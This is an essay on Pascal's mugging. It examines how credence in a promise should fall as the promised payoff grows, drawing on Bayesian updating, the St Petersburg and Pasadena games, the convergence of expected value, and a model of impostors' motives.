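# Should a promise become less credible as its promised payoff grows?

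## The offer, and what has to be judged

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger asks you for something small, such as the money in your wallet, and promises something enormous in return. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you decide by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, a large enough promise makes handing it over look like the better choice, however little you trust him. The thought experiment is named after Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life even if the chance of receiving it is small. The mugger promises only finite rewards, so objections that depend on the peculiarities of infinity do not apply.

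Most people would keep their money, but it is harder to say which part of the calculation they should change. One natural answer is that a promise deserves less belief as its payoff grows. A man who offers to double your money might do it, one who offers to multiply it by a thousand probably won't, and one who offers more happiness than a galaxy could hold is even less believable. Whether this answer is right, and whether belief should fall fast enough to justify keeping the money, depends on how one ought to set degrees of belief.

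### Two versions of the mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and claims that our world is a computer simulation. If he isn't paid, he says, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the number has too many digits to write out, even with every atom in the universe for ink. Yudkowsky chose a number so large that it would outweigh any doubt about the stranger's claim. Even if the probability that he is telling the truth were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would still give, near enough, 3↑↑↑↑3. The arithmetic is the same in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the stranger instead offers, for five dollars, to save that many people from death and let them live long and happy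 lives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is the version that other philosophers have since continued. It is a short dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to come back tomorrow with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance that he will at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times instead. Pascal still declines, because he doubts that the man has so much money. He might give a payment of 100 livres a 1 in 1,000 chance, but he gives 20,000 a much lower one.

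The mugger then offers happy life instead of money, saying he has magical powers and can grant any finite amount of it. He asks how probable Pascal thinks it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this answer. He promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10¹⁸. Pascal values every happy day equally and considers his wallet worth one such day, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days is worth 100 days to him, or 100 times as much as the wallet. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands it over.

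The trick depends largely on who speaks first. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares it to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. Bostrom's mugger has arranged to go second, so once Pascal has said "1 in *n*", he only has to promise more than *n*. Baumann also notices that Pascal had already lowered his estimate once, when the offer rose from 100 livres to 20,000, and that the mugger didn't object. Pascal could have kept lowering it as the offers grew. A LessWrong post, *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, states the general rule that no single probability can be set before the promise is made, because the probability should depend on the amount promised.

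That defeats the mugger's method, but it hardly solves the problem. Yudkowsky's stranger names his number at the start and never asks what you think of him, and you still have to decide how likely his claim about 3↑↑↑↑3 lives is. Yudkowsky considers Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ happy days too small to cause trouble because, as he writes in *Pascal's Muggle*, he would readily put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. For him the trouble begins with numbers like a googolplex, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Such numbers can be named in a few words, but they are too large for any ordinary degree of doubt to offset.

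All of this arises only if value has no upper limit. Bostrom's Pascal says this is true of his own values, and what follows assumes it for the sake of argument.

### Credence, evidence and expected payoff

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Credences have to obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states these rules for a list of possibilities that exclude one another and together cover every case. Your credences in them may not be negative and must sum to 1, and your credence in any claim is the sum of your credences in the possibilities that make it true. The later argument relies on the requirement to sum to 1, because it means that raising your credence in one possibility lowers your total credence in the others.

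Your *prior* is your credence before you take a given piece of evidence into account, and your *posterior* is your credence afterwards. What takes you from one to the other is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

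posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A *bit* of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, so *n* bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power *n*. Twenty bits multiply them by 1,048,576. Yudkowsky points out that this much evidence is easy to get. If you toss a coin twenty times and write down the result, you readily believe in that exact sequence, even though its prior probability was less than one in a million.

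The *expected payoff* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its payoff. Suppose a stranger offers you 1,000 dollars tomorrow for 5 dollars today, and each dollar matters to you as much as the last. If your credence that he will pay is 1 in 100, you have a 1 in 100 chance of gaining 995 dollars and a 99 in 100 chance of losing 5 dollars, so your expected gain is 5 dollars. If your credence is 1 in 1,000, you have an expected loss of 4 dollars. You would break even, on average, at a credence of 1 in 200.

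Now suppose he raises the offer to a million dollars. If your credence stays at 1 in 1,000, the promise is worth 1,000 dollars to you and you ought to pay. If it drops to 1 in a million, the promise is worth one dollar and you should keep your five. If your credence stays fixed as the promise grows, you ought to pay once he promises more than the price divided by your credence. This is true whether your credence is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 quadrillion.

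### What he could do, and what he will do given that he says so

Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. The first is the prior probability that a stranger could and would deliver some amount *N*, judged before he says anything. The second is the probability that he will deliver *N*, given that he has just promised it. Only the second goes into the decision, and its odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

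In the 1,000-dollar example, perhaps one stranger in 100,000 has both the money and the inclination to hand it over for 5 dollars, which gives a prior of 1 in 100,000. If such a person is 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to make the offer, your credence after hearing it should be about 1 in 100, and the offer is worth accepting. If he is only 100 times as likely to make it, your credence should be about 1 in 1,000, and the offer is not worth accepting. With the same prior, a difference of a little over three bits of evidence changes the decision.

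As *N* grows, the prior and the likelihood ratio can both change, for unrelated reasons. The prior falls because fewer people can deliver a million dollars than a thousand. The change in the likelihood ratio depends on what sort of number a liar would choose. A tiny prior does not guarantee a tiny posterior, as the twenty coin tosses show. Making a promise also does not always make it more credible. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that a being with powers beyond our dimension would have little need to mug anyone, so asking for the wallet is evidence against having such powers. If they are right, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and Pascal should believe the mugger's claim less after hearing the offer than before.

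Separating the two probabilities shows where Bostrom's Pascal went wrong. He settled on 10⁻¹⁶ before he knew what the promise would be, and he did not reconsider when he heard "1,000 quadrillion days", which was new information. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of the dialogue, the mugger admits that a lower credence would be perfectly proper once Pascal has heard the amount. The deal breaks even at a credence of 10⁻¹⁸, so Pascal would have kept his wallet if he had lowered his estimate more than a hundredfold.

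In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend tells Pascal after the event that the offer is good if his credence is 10⁻¹⁶ and bad if it is 10⁻¹⁹, and that people are poor at estimating probabilities anywhere near that size. So Pascal can't rely on his sense of how shifty the man looks. He needs a principle for how his belief should vary with *N*.

### Three questions

Hiller and Hasan let Pascal try to supply one. He tells the mugger that his credence in a promise of *x* days of bliss is 1 divided by 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000). This is about one in a billion for a single day and shrinks as *x* grows, so no promise is ever worth more than a millionth of a day to him. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever he offers *x* days, 2ˣ others like him silently promise the same. Summed over all the amounts he might name, the expected payoff now has no finite value,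 even after it is divided by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for doubts about the Boss. Pascal responds with a new function that has 2ˣ in the denominator, which makes the payoff tiny again. The mugger asks what would *independently* motivate this function. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what it should look like, apart from his wish to keep the sum finite.

Pascal has run three questions together, as people who discuss the mugging often do.

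*How fast must credence fall if expected payoff is to stay bounded?* This is a mathematical question that one can answer without knowing anything about muggers. It applies to more than single offers, a point Yudkowsky regretted leaving obscure in his original post. An action's expected payoff is a sum over every hypothesis about what might follow from it, including wild ones in which your slightest act affects more people than there are atoms in the visible universe. If the stakes in those hypotheses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sum never settles on a value, and expected payoffs can no longer rank one action above another. Resolving never to deal with muggers doesn't solve that problem. Still, an answer would tell us only what a well-behaved credence looks like, and Pascal's second function is well behaved.

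*Do the evidence and a sound prior make credence fall that fast?* Some fall is easy to justify. Bostrom's Pascal, for example, doubts that the mugger owns 20,000 livres. But credence can keep falling and still fall too slowly. If it halves each time the promise grows tenfold, the expected payoff still grows fivefold each time. The rules of probability permit many priors, so they do not settle the rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a lasting split between subjective Bayesians, who allow any coherent prior, and objective Bayesians, who hold that a prior must also be free from bias. On the subjective view, Pascal may choose a prior that makes his credence fall quickly, but his neighbour may choose one that makes it fall slowly and hand over his wallet. To show that the neighbour is mistaken, one would need a fact about the world, or a principle of good reasoning, that makes larger promises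 less probable at the required rate.

The solution that Hiller and Hasan themselves favour also answers this question, although it seems to avoid it. A passer-by tells Pascal that he might equally well receive his 1,000 quadrillion days as a reward for *refusing*. On this view, every wild possibility that favours paying is matched by one that favours refusing, and they cancel. This implies that the mugger's words make the reward no more likely if Pascal pays than if he doesn't. Yudkowsky had rejected the idea ten years earlier, arguing that nothing forces the two sides to balance exactly, and that with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake the slightest imbalance would decide the matter. He seems to be right that the balance cannot simply be assumed. The mugger has said which action he will reward, and it takes an argument about his honesty to show that this makes no difference.

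*If the evidence and a sound prior do not bring credence down fast enough, may we demand that it fall anyway?* The reason to do so is that otherwise we would have to pay. In 2007 Yudkowsky considered giving less credence to any hypothesis that needs a vast amount of computation, and asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" A similar objection is made to a well-known argument for the rules of probability, which holds that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the worry that this gives only a practical reason for a rule about belief. Demanding that credence fall for the sake of our decisions looks even harder to justify, since it would fix how strongly we believe one particular claim about the world.

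You can refuse the mugger without changing your beliefs about him, for example by adopting a decision rule that ignores very small probabilities. Lowering your credence in his promise commits you to more, because a credence also determines how you must respond to future evidence. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in a googol in order to keep five dollars, you will need about 332 bits of evidence in his favor before you consider it even odds.

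## Calculating how fast credence must fall

How fast credence must fall depends on what you want the fall to achieve. You may only want to keep your money, whatever number the mugger names. You may also want each action to have a definite expected payoff, so that you can compare actions. Or you may want your choices not to depend mainly on outcomes that you will almost certainly never see.

### Refusing any single offer

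Let *N* be the promised payoff, *p*(*N*) your credence that the mugger will deliver it once you have heard him promise it, and *c* the price he asks, in the same units as *N*. His promise is worth *p*(*N*) × *N* to you, so no offer beats its price if

*p*(*N*) ≤ *c*/*N* for every *N*.

We can call this the price test. Bostrom's Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so for him *c* is 1. He passes if he gives a promise of 1,000 days a credence of at most 1 in 1,000, a promise of a million days at most 1 in a million, and so on. Each time the promise grows tenfold, the highest credence that passes falls to a tenth of what it was, and in this sense a promise has to become *proportionally* less credible.

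Whether to accept the offer depends on the price as well as on how fast credence falls. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines that your credence in the offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives is exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger points out that five dollars then buys one life on average, which is a good bargain. You know of better ones, but you propose a smaller deal of 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny, and he agrees. Your credence in the smaller promise is 500 times higher, so you have bought one expected life for a penny.

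At a credence of exactly 1/*N*, every promise is worth one life, whatever *N* is, so whether you should accept depends only on the price. Suppose five dollars would save a thousandth of a life if you gave it to a good charity. Then *c* is 0.001, and a credence of 1/*N* is 1,000 times too high for you to refuse the five-dollar offer and 500,000 times too high for you to refuse the penny offer. No fixed multiple of 1/*N* is low enough for you to refuse at every price, since the mugger can always ask for less. But if *p*(*N*) × *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, the largest promises are worth almost nothing to you, and a mugger who wants your money would do better to promise fewer lives.

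### Adding up everything that might follow

Your credences can pass the price test for every offer and still give you no finite expected payoff. The test uses credences from different conversations. *p*(1,000) is how much you would believe the mugger if he promised 1,000, and *p*(1,000,000) is how much you would believe him if he promised a million. But within a single conversation, you also have credences in many mutually exclusive outcomes. The mugger might deliver exactly what he promised, ten times as much, or something he never mentioned. If six such outcomes each add a fifth of the price to your expected payoff, no single one justifies paying, but their total exceeds the price. With infinitely many outcomes, the total may not be finite.

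The standard example is the St Petersburg game, which grew out of a problem Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *k*, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, you win 2ᵏ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calculates the expected payoff as ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. This sum is infinite, although every prize is finite and three times out of four you win 4 or less.

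Early answers to the puzzle relied on money mattering less the more you have. Menger showed in 1934 that this isn't enough, because you can raise the prizes enough to make up for it. The modern version therefore states the prizes in units of value to the player, and Pascal's happy days are already such a unit.

In the St Petersburg game, your credence in each prize is exactly one divided by the prize, so it falls in proportion as the prizes grow, and each prize alone is worth only 1. At a price of 1, you would pass the price test on every prize separately, yet you ought to pay any finite price for the whole game.

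For the total expected payoff to be finite, credence must fall faster than the prize grows, by a factor that itself grows fast enough. Suppose your credence in a prize of 2ᵏ is 2⁻ᵏ/*k*. Multiplying each prize by its credence gives contributions of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. If you divide by *k*² instead, the contributions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which sum to about 1.64. (The credences themselves sum to about 0.58, leaving 0.42 for winning nothing.) For a prize of about 10³⁰, dividing by *k* gives a credence of about 8 × 10⁻³³, and dividing by *k*² gives about 8 × 10⁻³⁵. People probably can't distinguish between credences this small by judging how honest a stranger looks.

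No rate of fall is fast enough for every scale of payoffs. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) proves that for any sequence of probabilities that never increases, some sequence of utilities that never decreases makes the expected utility diverge. For example, if each outcome's payoff is one divided by its probability, every outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum over infinitely many outcomes diverges. The credences 2⁻ᵏ/*k*² work for prizes of 2ᵏ but fail for prizes of 4ᵏ. An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, constructs a failure of this kind from a simplicity prior, with weights that fall as 1/*m* while payoffs grow as *m*↑↑↑*m*. Whether credence falls fast enough therefore depends on the payoffs, which is why Pascal had to replace his function when the mugger's Boss changed what was on offer.

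Yudkowsky raises a related objection to a credence of exactly 1/*N*. If you give 1/3↑↑↑3 to saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1) to saving one life more, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. He wants to add a complexity penalty for this reason. If the possibilities exclude one another, you could not hold all those credences at once, because they would sum to more than 1 before the number of lives had tripled. Credences proportional to 1/*N*² can sum to 1, but each number then contributes an amount proportional to 1/*N*, and those contributions still have an infinite sum. So 1/*N*² falls too slowly when every whole number is a possible payoff, although a fall slightly faster than 1/*N* was enough when only powers of two were possible.

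### Measuring the fall by the tail

The spacing of the possible payoffs no longer matters if you ask instead how probable it is that the payoff exceeds some amount *x*. Statisticians call this the tail of the distribution. For payoffs that cannot be negative,

expected payoff = the area under the graph of P(payoff > *x*), from *x* = 0 upwards.

You can calculate the expected value of a payoff in whole days by adding up what each day contributes. You receive the fiftieth day only if the payoff is at least 50 days, so its contribution is the probability of getting 50 days or more. Adding these probabilities for every day gives the expected payoff.

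Suppose you are sure to get at least 1, and the tail above 1 is 1/*x*. The area up to *x* = 1 is 1. The area from 1 to 10 is about 2.3, and every further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the expected payoff is infinite. If the tail instead falls slightly faster, as 1/*x*^1.1, the area from 1 to 10 is about 2.06, the area from 10 to 100 is about 1.63, and each further factor of ten adds about a fifth less than the one before. These areas sum to 10, and adding the area of 1 below *x* = 1 gives an expected payoff of 11.

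For a tail of 1/*x*^*a* that starts at *x* = 1, the expected payoff is 1 + 1/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The St Petersburg game and the 1/*N*² credences both have infinite expected payoffs because their tails fall roughly as 1/*x*. This proportional decline is the borderline case, *a* = 1, and any larger *a* would make the expected payoff finite.

The expected payoff therefore depends heavily on very small differences in the tail. With *a* = 1.01 it is 101, yet at *x* = 10 billion the probability is 1 in 12.6 billion, close to the 1 in 10 billion given by the tail with an infinite expectation. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that distributions of this sort are very sensitive to their distant tails, for instance to whether the upper limit is really infinity or perhaps just 10¹⁰⁰. In the St Petersburg game, the expected payoff grows only as the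 logarithm of the largest prize counted. It is just 332 if the bank pays nothing on prizes above 10¹⁰⁰, and more than three googol if that limit is a googolplex. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the serious trouble starts with numbers like a googolplex, because at the borderline rate a merely astronomical cap still leaves a modest expected payoff.

### Long shots that survive convergence

A finite expected payoff can still come largely from outcomes that almost never happen. If the probability of a payoff above x is 1/x^1.1 for x ≥ 1, outcomes above 10¹⁰ contribute a tenth of the expected payoff of 11, with a total probability of only 10⁻¹¹. Half the time you would receive less than 1.9.

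| Tail beyond *x* = 1 | Expected payoff | Half of it comes from payoffs above | Chance of a payoff that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x^2 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 1/x^1.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 8 |
| 1/x^1.1 | 11 | 1,024 | 1 in 2,048 |
| 1/x^1.01 | 101 | about 10³⁰ | about 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

How fast credence must fall to prevent this depends on how much you let long shots influence the expected payoff. With these tails, the share of the expected payoff from outcomes above *x* is 1/x^(a−1). If you want outcomes above a million to contribute at most one percent of the total, *a* must be at least 4/3. Both the million and the one percent are choices that the mathematics doesn't determine.

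Even when the expected payoff converges, it can still favor paying the mugger. Imagine someone who gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a promise of a googolplex lives and no chance to anything larger. His expected payoff is finite, but it is a thousandth of a googolplex, so maximizing it would mean handing over everything he owns. Convergence depends only on what happens as payoffs grow without end, so it is compatible with any finite list of credences, however high. Yudkowsky writes in *Pascal's Muggle* that his sums can converge only if he gives the mugger's 3↑↑↑3 lives a credence of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less. Convergence does not require this, since no single credence can make a sum diverge. Nor would applying the same rule to every such number guarantee convergence, as the St Petersburg game shows. To refuse the mugger on grounds of expected payoff, you need the total expected gain from paying to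 be finite and smaller than the price.

A different theory of choice might remove the influence of long shots, but it would have another flaw. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable features. A *reckless* theory requires you to give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain. A *timid* theory permits you to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

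Maximising expected payoff when payoffs have no upper limit is reckless, however fast your credence falls. Someone who steeply discounts the mugger's promise is making a claim about the world, namely that such chances do not come up, or come up only with probabilities too small to matter.

### When nobody is making an offer

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) compares paying the mugger with giving the same money to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets might save a child who grows up to discover a way into other dimensions and rescues vast numbers of people there. This isn't obviously less likely than the mugger's story. Every action has remote possibilities like these, so your choice should depend on how the possible outcomes of the two actions differ.

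Two actions can sometimes be compared even when both have infinite expected payoffs. Suppose a god will play the St Petersburg game on humanity's behalf tomorrow, whatever you do. Paying the mugger and keeping your money then both have an infinite expected payoff, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer. But if the mugger's promise is empty, paying leaves you five dollars worse off in every possible outcome, so you should keep the money. This comparison takes the difference between the two actions' payoffs in each outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's probability, and adds up the results.

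The problem returns if your action affects the probabilities. Suppose each prize of 2ᵏ has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ if you pay and 0.999 × 2⁻ᵏ if you don't. Each prize then adds 0.001 in favour of paying, and with infinitely many prizes there is no finite sum. The same is true for a bias of one part in a billion.

If some of the remote possibilities are good and others bad, the expected value may be undefined rather than infinite. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, you toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, you receive 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and lose that amount when *n* is even. The contributions to the expected value are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69. If you take two gains for every loss, they come to about 1.04, and if you take two losses for every gain, about 0.35. You can get any total by reordering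 them, and the outcomes of an action have no privileged order.

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the alternative to playing is a sure payoff of 100. Expected value theory permits either choice because the game has no expected payoff to compare with 100. The paper also considers a rule based on stochastic dominance, under which one option beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. This rule also permits either choice here, though it forbids throwing away five dollars when nothing else changes.

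Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that we face this problem in every moral decision. He assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in the lives it contains, and that we should maximise the expected total. One of his arguments is that somebody might play a Pasadena game one day, and any chance of this leaves the total without an expected value. He regards that argument as inconclusive. You might know that nobody ever will, and giving some probability to every possible amount of value is a much weaker commitment than giving some to every possible distribution of it. That distinction helps anyone who wants a convergent discount, because the credences 2⁻ᵏ/*k*² leave every prize possible, however large, and still give a finite expected payoff.

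Wilkinson puts more weight on a model of the distant future in which life spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. The probability of larger total amounts of life then falls so slowly that the expected total is infinite, and since that life might be good or bad, the expected value is undefined. It stays undefined if we combine this model with one whose expected value is defined, as long as this model keeps some probability. On expected value theory alone, no real action would then be better than any other. One could dispute whether the model deserves any probability, since such growth may be physically impossible. Wilkinson replies that we do not know that it is.

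The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game by arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar, because he is pretending to have an unlimited bank. Hájek and Smithson replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that any nonzero credence in the promise makes its expected payoff infinite. Keeping your expected payoff finite therefore requires a credence of exactly zero in the unlimited game. No evidence could then change your mind, because a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds you start with, and those odds are zero.

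You can at least give some credence to limited versions of the game. If the bank stops paying after *K* tosses, the game is worth *K*. If your credence that the limit is *K* tosses falls as 1/*K*³, the expected payoff is only about 1.4. Your credence can fall much more slowly than the top prize grows because each extra toss doubles that prize but halves the chance of winning it.

Some philosophers would rather extend expected value theory than require expected values to converge. Ord gives divergent sums infinite values of different sizes, so that half a chance of a St Petersburg game is worth half as much as the game. Others rank such gambles without giving them numbers, and Wilkinson argues that a strong enough extension of the theory can evaluate even the prospects he describes. If one of these proposals succeeds, we could still rank our actions when their expected values diverge. But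 that wouldn't justify refusing to give a mugger your five dollars. On Ord's method, any positive real chance of playing the St Petersburg game has infinite value, so if the mugger offers the game and you give him the slightest credence, you should pay.

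## Discounting for the speaker's motives

The mugger wants your money, and a liar who wants money has an incentive to promise more than an honest person would. A common reply to the mugging is therefore that a larger promise is stronger evidence of a lie. This gives a reason for credence to fall as the promise grows, independent of any need to keep sums finite. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal could offer no such independent reason for the functions he invented.

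Baumann's reply to Bostrom's dialogue appeared in the same issue of *Analysis*. Baumann argues that Pascal's probability should depend on the size of the promise, as it did at first, when the mugger was still offering money. He ends with a counter-offer in the mugger's style, which gives the mugger no wallet today but the prospect of a much fuller one tomorrow.

Pascal lowered his estimate because he doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres. This doubt about the man's means matters much less once he claims magical powers, because someone who can conjure up a thousand happy days can presumably conjure up a quadrillion in the same way. Bostrom's Pascal seems to agree. He gives the powers a chance of one in a quadrillion, and he thinks it only ten times less likely that the man has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant.

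The argument from motive is supposed to work even here, because a liar can exaggerate magic as easily as money. In one version found on internet forums, the more a mugger promises, the more likely he is to be trying to outbid every other mugger. As the promise grows, this becomes practically certain, and the chance that he is telling the truth goes to zero. Some people also conclude that paying becomes more likely to cause the threatened harm than to prevent it. That doesn't follow, because wanting five dollars gives an impostor neither the power nor a reason to do the opposite of what he says.

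Even without that last step, the argument does not establish how fast credence falls. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* offers no proof that it falls fast enough, only the judgement that in so strange a situation, a claim to do ten times as much is at least ten times less likely. The price test requires that rate, so the judgement needs some support.

### The odds that a promise is true

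The derivation that follows is original here and comes from none of the works cited, though it only applies the rule for updating odds. Let π(*N*) be the share of speakers who are able and willing to deliver *N* for the price asked, and *h*(*N*) the chance that such a speaker makes you this particular offer. Let λ be the share of speakers who are impostors, meaning people who make offers of this kind and will not keep them. Finally, let *q*(*N*) be the chance that an impostor names *N*. Then π(*N*)*h*(*N*) is the share of speakers who promise *N* and will deliver it, and λ*q*(*N*) is the share who promise *N* falsely. Once you have heard the promise,

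odds that it is true = π(*N*)*h*(*N*) / (λ*q*(*N*)).

The argument from motive is about *q*(*N*). If impostors prefer to promise a certain number, *q* is higher at that number and the odds that the promise is genuine are lower, even if just as many people could keep it.

Suppose one stranger in ten million would really hand over about a million dollars in exchange for 5 dollars, and one in a hundred is an impostor. A fifth of the impostors promise exactly 1,000,000 dollars, and one in a million promises 1,037,500. Genuine givers also favor round numbers, but less strongly, because some are giving away a particular sum, such as the proceeds of a house sale. One in 50 genuine givers offers exactly a million, and one in 10,000 offers 1,037,500.

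| Promise in dollars | Speakers who promise it and will pay | Speakers who promise it falsely | Odds that it is true | Value of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a thousand | 1 to 1,000,000 | about 1 dollar |
| 1,037,500 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 to 1,000 | about 1,036 dollars |

In the LessWrong discussion *Pascal's Mugging and Bayes*, one participant calls it fairly clear that credence should fall steadily as the promised number rises, and another asks why. A defender of the steady fall answers that otherwise a mugger could sometimes make his claim more believable by adding one person. That need not be a problem. In the example, it makes sense to refuse the million and accept the slightly larger offer, because liars are fond of the round million and the larger sum does not raise the same suspicion.

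However, the round million is suspicious only by comparison. Before the stranger spoke, the chance that he would hand over a million was 1 in 10 million, and his promise made that chance ten times higher. The promise would have lowered that chance only if fewer than one in 500 genuine givers made that offer.

Odd sums would lose their advantage once people began to pay for them, because impostors would start naming them too. The promise of 1,037,500 dollars becomes a bad bet once more than about one impostor in 4,800 makes it. The best case for the argument from motive is probably that impostors switch to whichever promise people still believe, and more of them make it until it is no longer worth paying for.

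### How far impostors can lower the odds

There is a limit to this, because *q*(*N*) is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Whatever numbers impostors choose,

odds that the promise is true ≥ π(*N*)*h*(*N*) / λ.

If all the impostors in the example promised exactly a million, rather than one in five of them, the odds would fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 5 million, the lowest this change could make them. More impostors would lower the odds again, and someone with a reputation for paying would surely attract more. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him of a gang that preys on people who maximise expected utility. But λ cannot exceed 1, so raising the share of impostors from one in a hundred speakers to nearly all of them would lower the odds by at most another factor of 100.

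Suppose a million people each ask you for 5 dollars and promise something in return, and one of them really will pay a million dollars. If 199,999 impostors also promise a million, anyone who makes you that promise has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being genuine, so the offer is worth exactly 5 dollars. If the genuine speaker will pay 10 million dollars instead, it would take 1,999,999 impostors promising the same amount to bring the offer's value down to 5 dollars, but there are only 999,999 other people in the crowd.

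The number of impostors needed to hide one genuine speaker thus grows in proportion to what he promises. Impostors can make every promise in the crowd a bad bet only if the total that genuine speakers deliver, averaged over everyone making offers, is no more than the price. Impostors can lower that average only by joining the crowd, which dilutes the genuine speakers by at most the factor 1/λ.

Each impostor also names only one number, so the values of *q*(*N*) add up to no more than 1. Impostors may prefer a million to a thousand and a billion to a million, but they can't keep preferring larger numbers forever. Among large enough numbers, *q*(*N*) has to be tiny for almost every one, and a small *q*(*N*) raises the odds.

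For a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives, impostors contribute almost nothing to lowering the odds. For the odds to fall to 1 in 3↑↑↑3, π(*N*)*h*(*N*) must be no larger than λ/3↑↑↑3, so practically all of the reduction must come from how few people could keep the promise or how seldom those people make it. Likewise, if the odds fall without limit as *N* grows, that fall must come from π(*N*), which expresses your prior, or from *h*(*N*), which describes the behaviour of honest speakers.

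Greed alone therefore does not support the forum argument about outbidding. Even if a mugger who names a vast number is almost certainly trying to name the largest one he can, the argument requires the chance that he is doing anything else to shrink at least as fast as 1/*N*. A genuine magician who wanted to persuade you might also choose a vast number. If genuine speakers choose among numbers exactly as impostors do, *h* and *q* rise and fall together, and the number is no evidence of which kind of speaker you have met.

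Robin Hanson made a more cautious suggestion in an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original post. He thought it might be more promising to assume that states of the world in which many people are hurt have a low correlation with what a random person claims he can bring about, rather than a low prior probability. If there is no correlation, the mugger is as likely to make his claim when it is false as when it is true, so hearing it should not change your credence. But this assumption doesn't lower the prior, so if the prior was already high enough to make you hand over your money, it still is.

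The fall might instead come from how honest speakers behave. Hiller and Hasan argue that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, which in these terms means that *h*(*N*) is small. One could add that *h*(*N*) shrinks as *N* grows, since five dollars matters less to someone who commands more. This seems right for ordinary wealth, as billionaires rarely ask strangers for five dollars.

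But need is not the only reason to ask for something. In Greek myth, Zeus and Hermes disguise themselves as poor travellers to see who will take them in. Suppose you allow one chance in a googol that a being with unlimited powers would test strangers in this way, and that it would pick its numbers much as impostors do. The odds that the promise is genuine then stay above a fixed level however large the payoff, and a mugger using Knuth's up-arrow notation can easily name a payoff large enough to outweigh those odds. To avoid this, you would have to be more certain about the psychology of such beings than you could reasonably be about anyone's.

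This reasoning also applies only if the speaker has something to gain. In another variant from the forums, a stranger asks for nothing and lets you choose how much happiness he will give you. You can't discount the amount for his motives, because you chose it.

### Offers that depend on your credence

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's stated credence largely determines the size of the promise, because the mugger offers 100 times what would make the deal fair at that credence. Had Pascal said 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger would, by the same rule, have offered 10²² days instead of 10¹⁸. The size of the promise therefore reflects a doubt that Pascal already knew he had.

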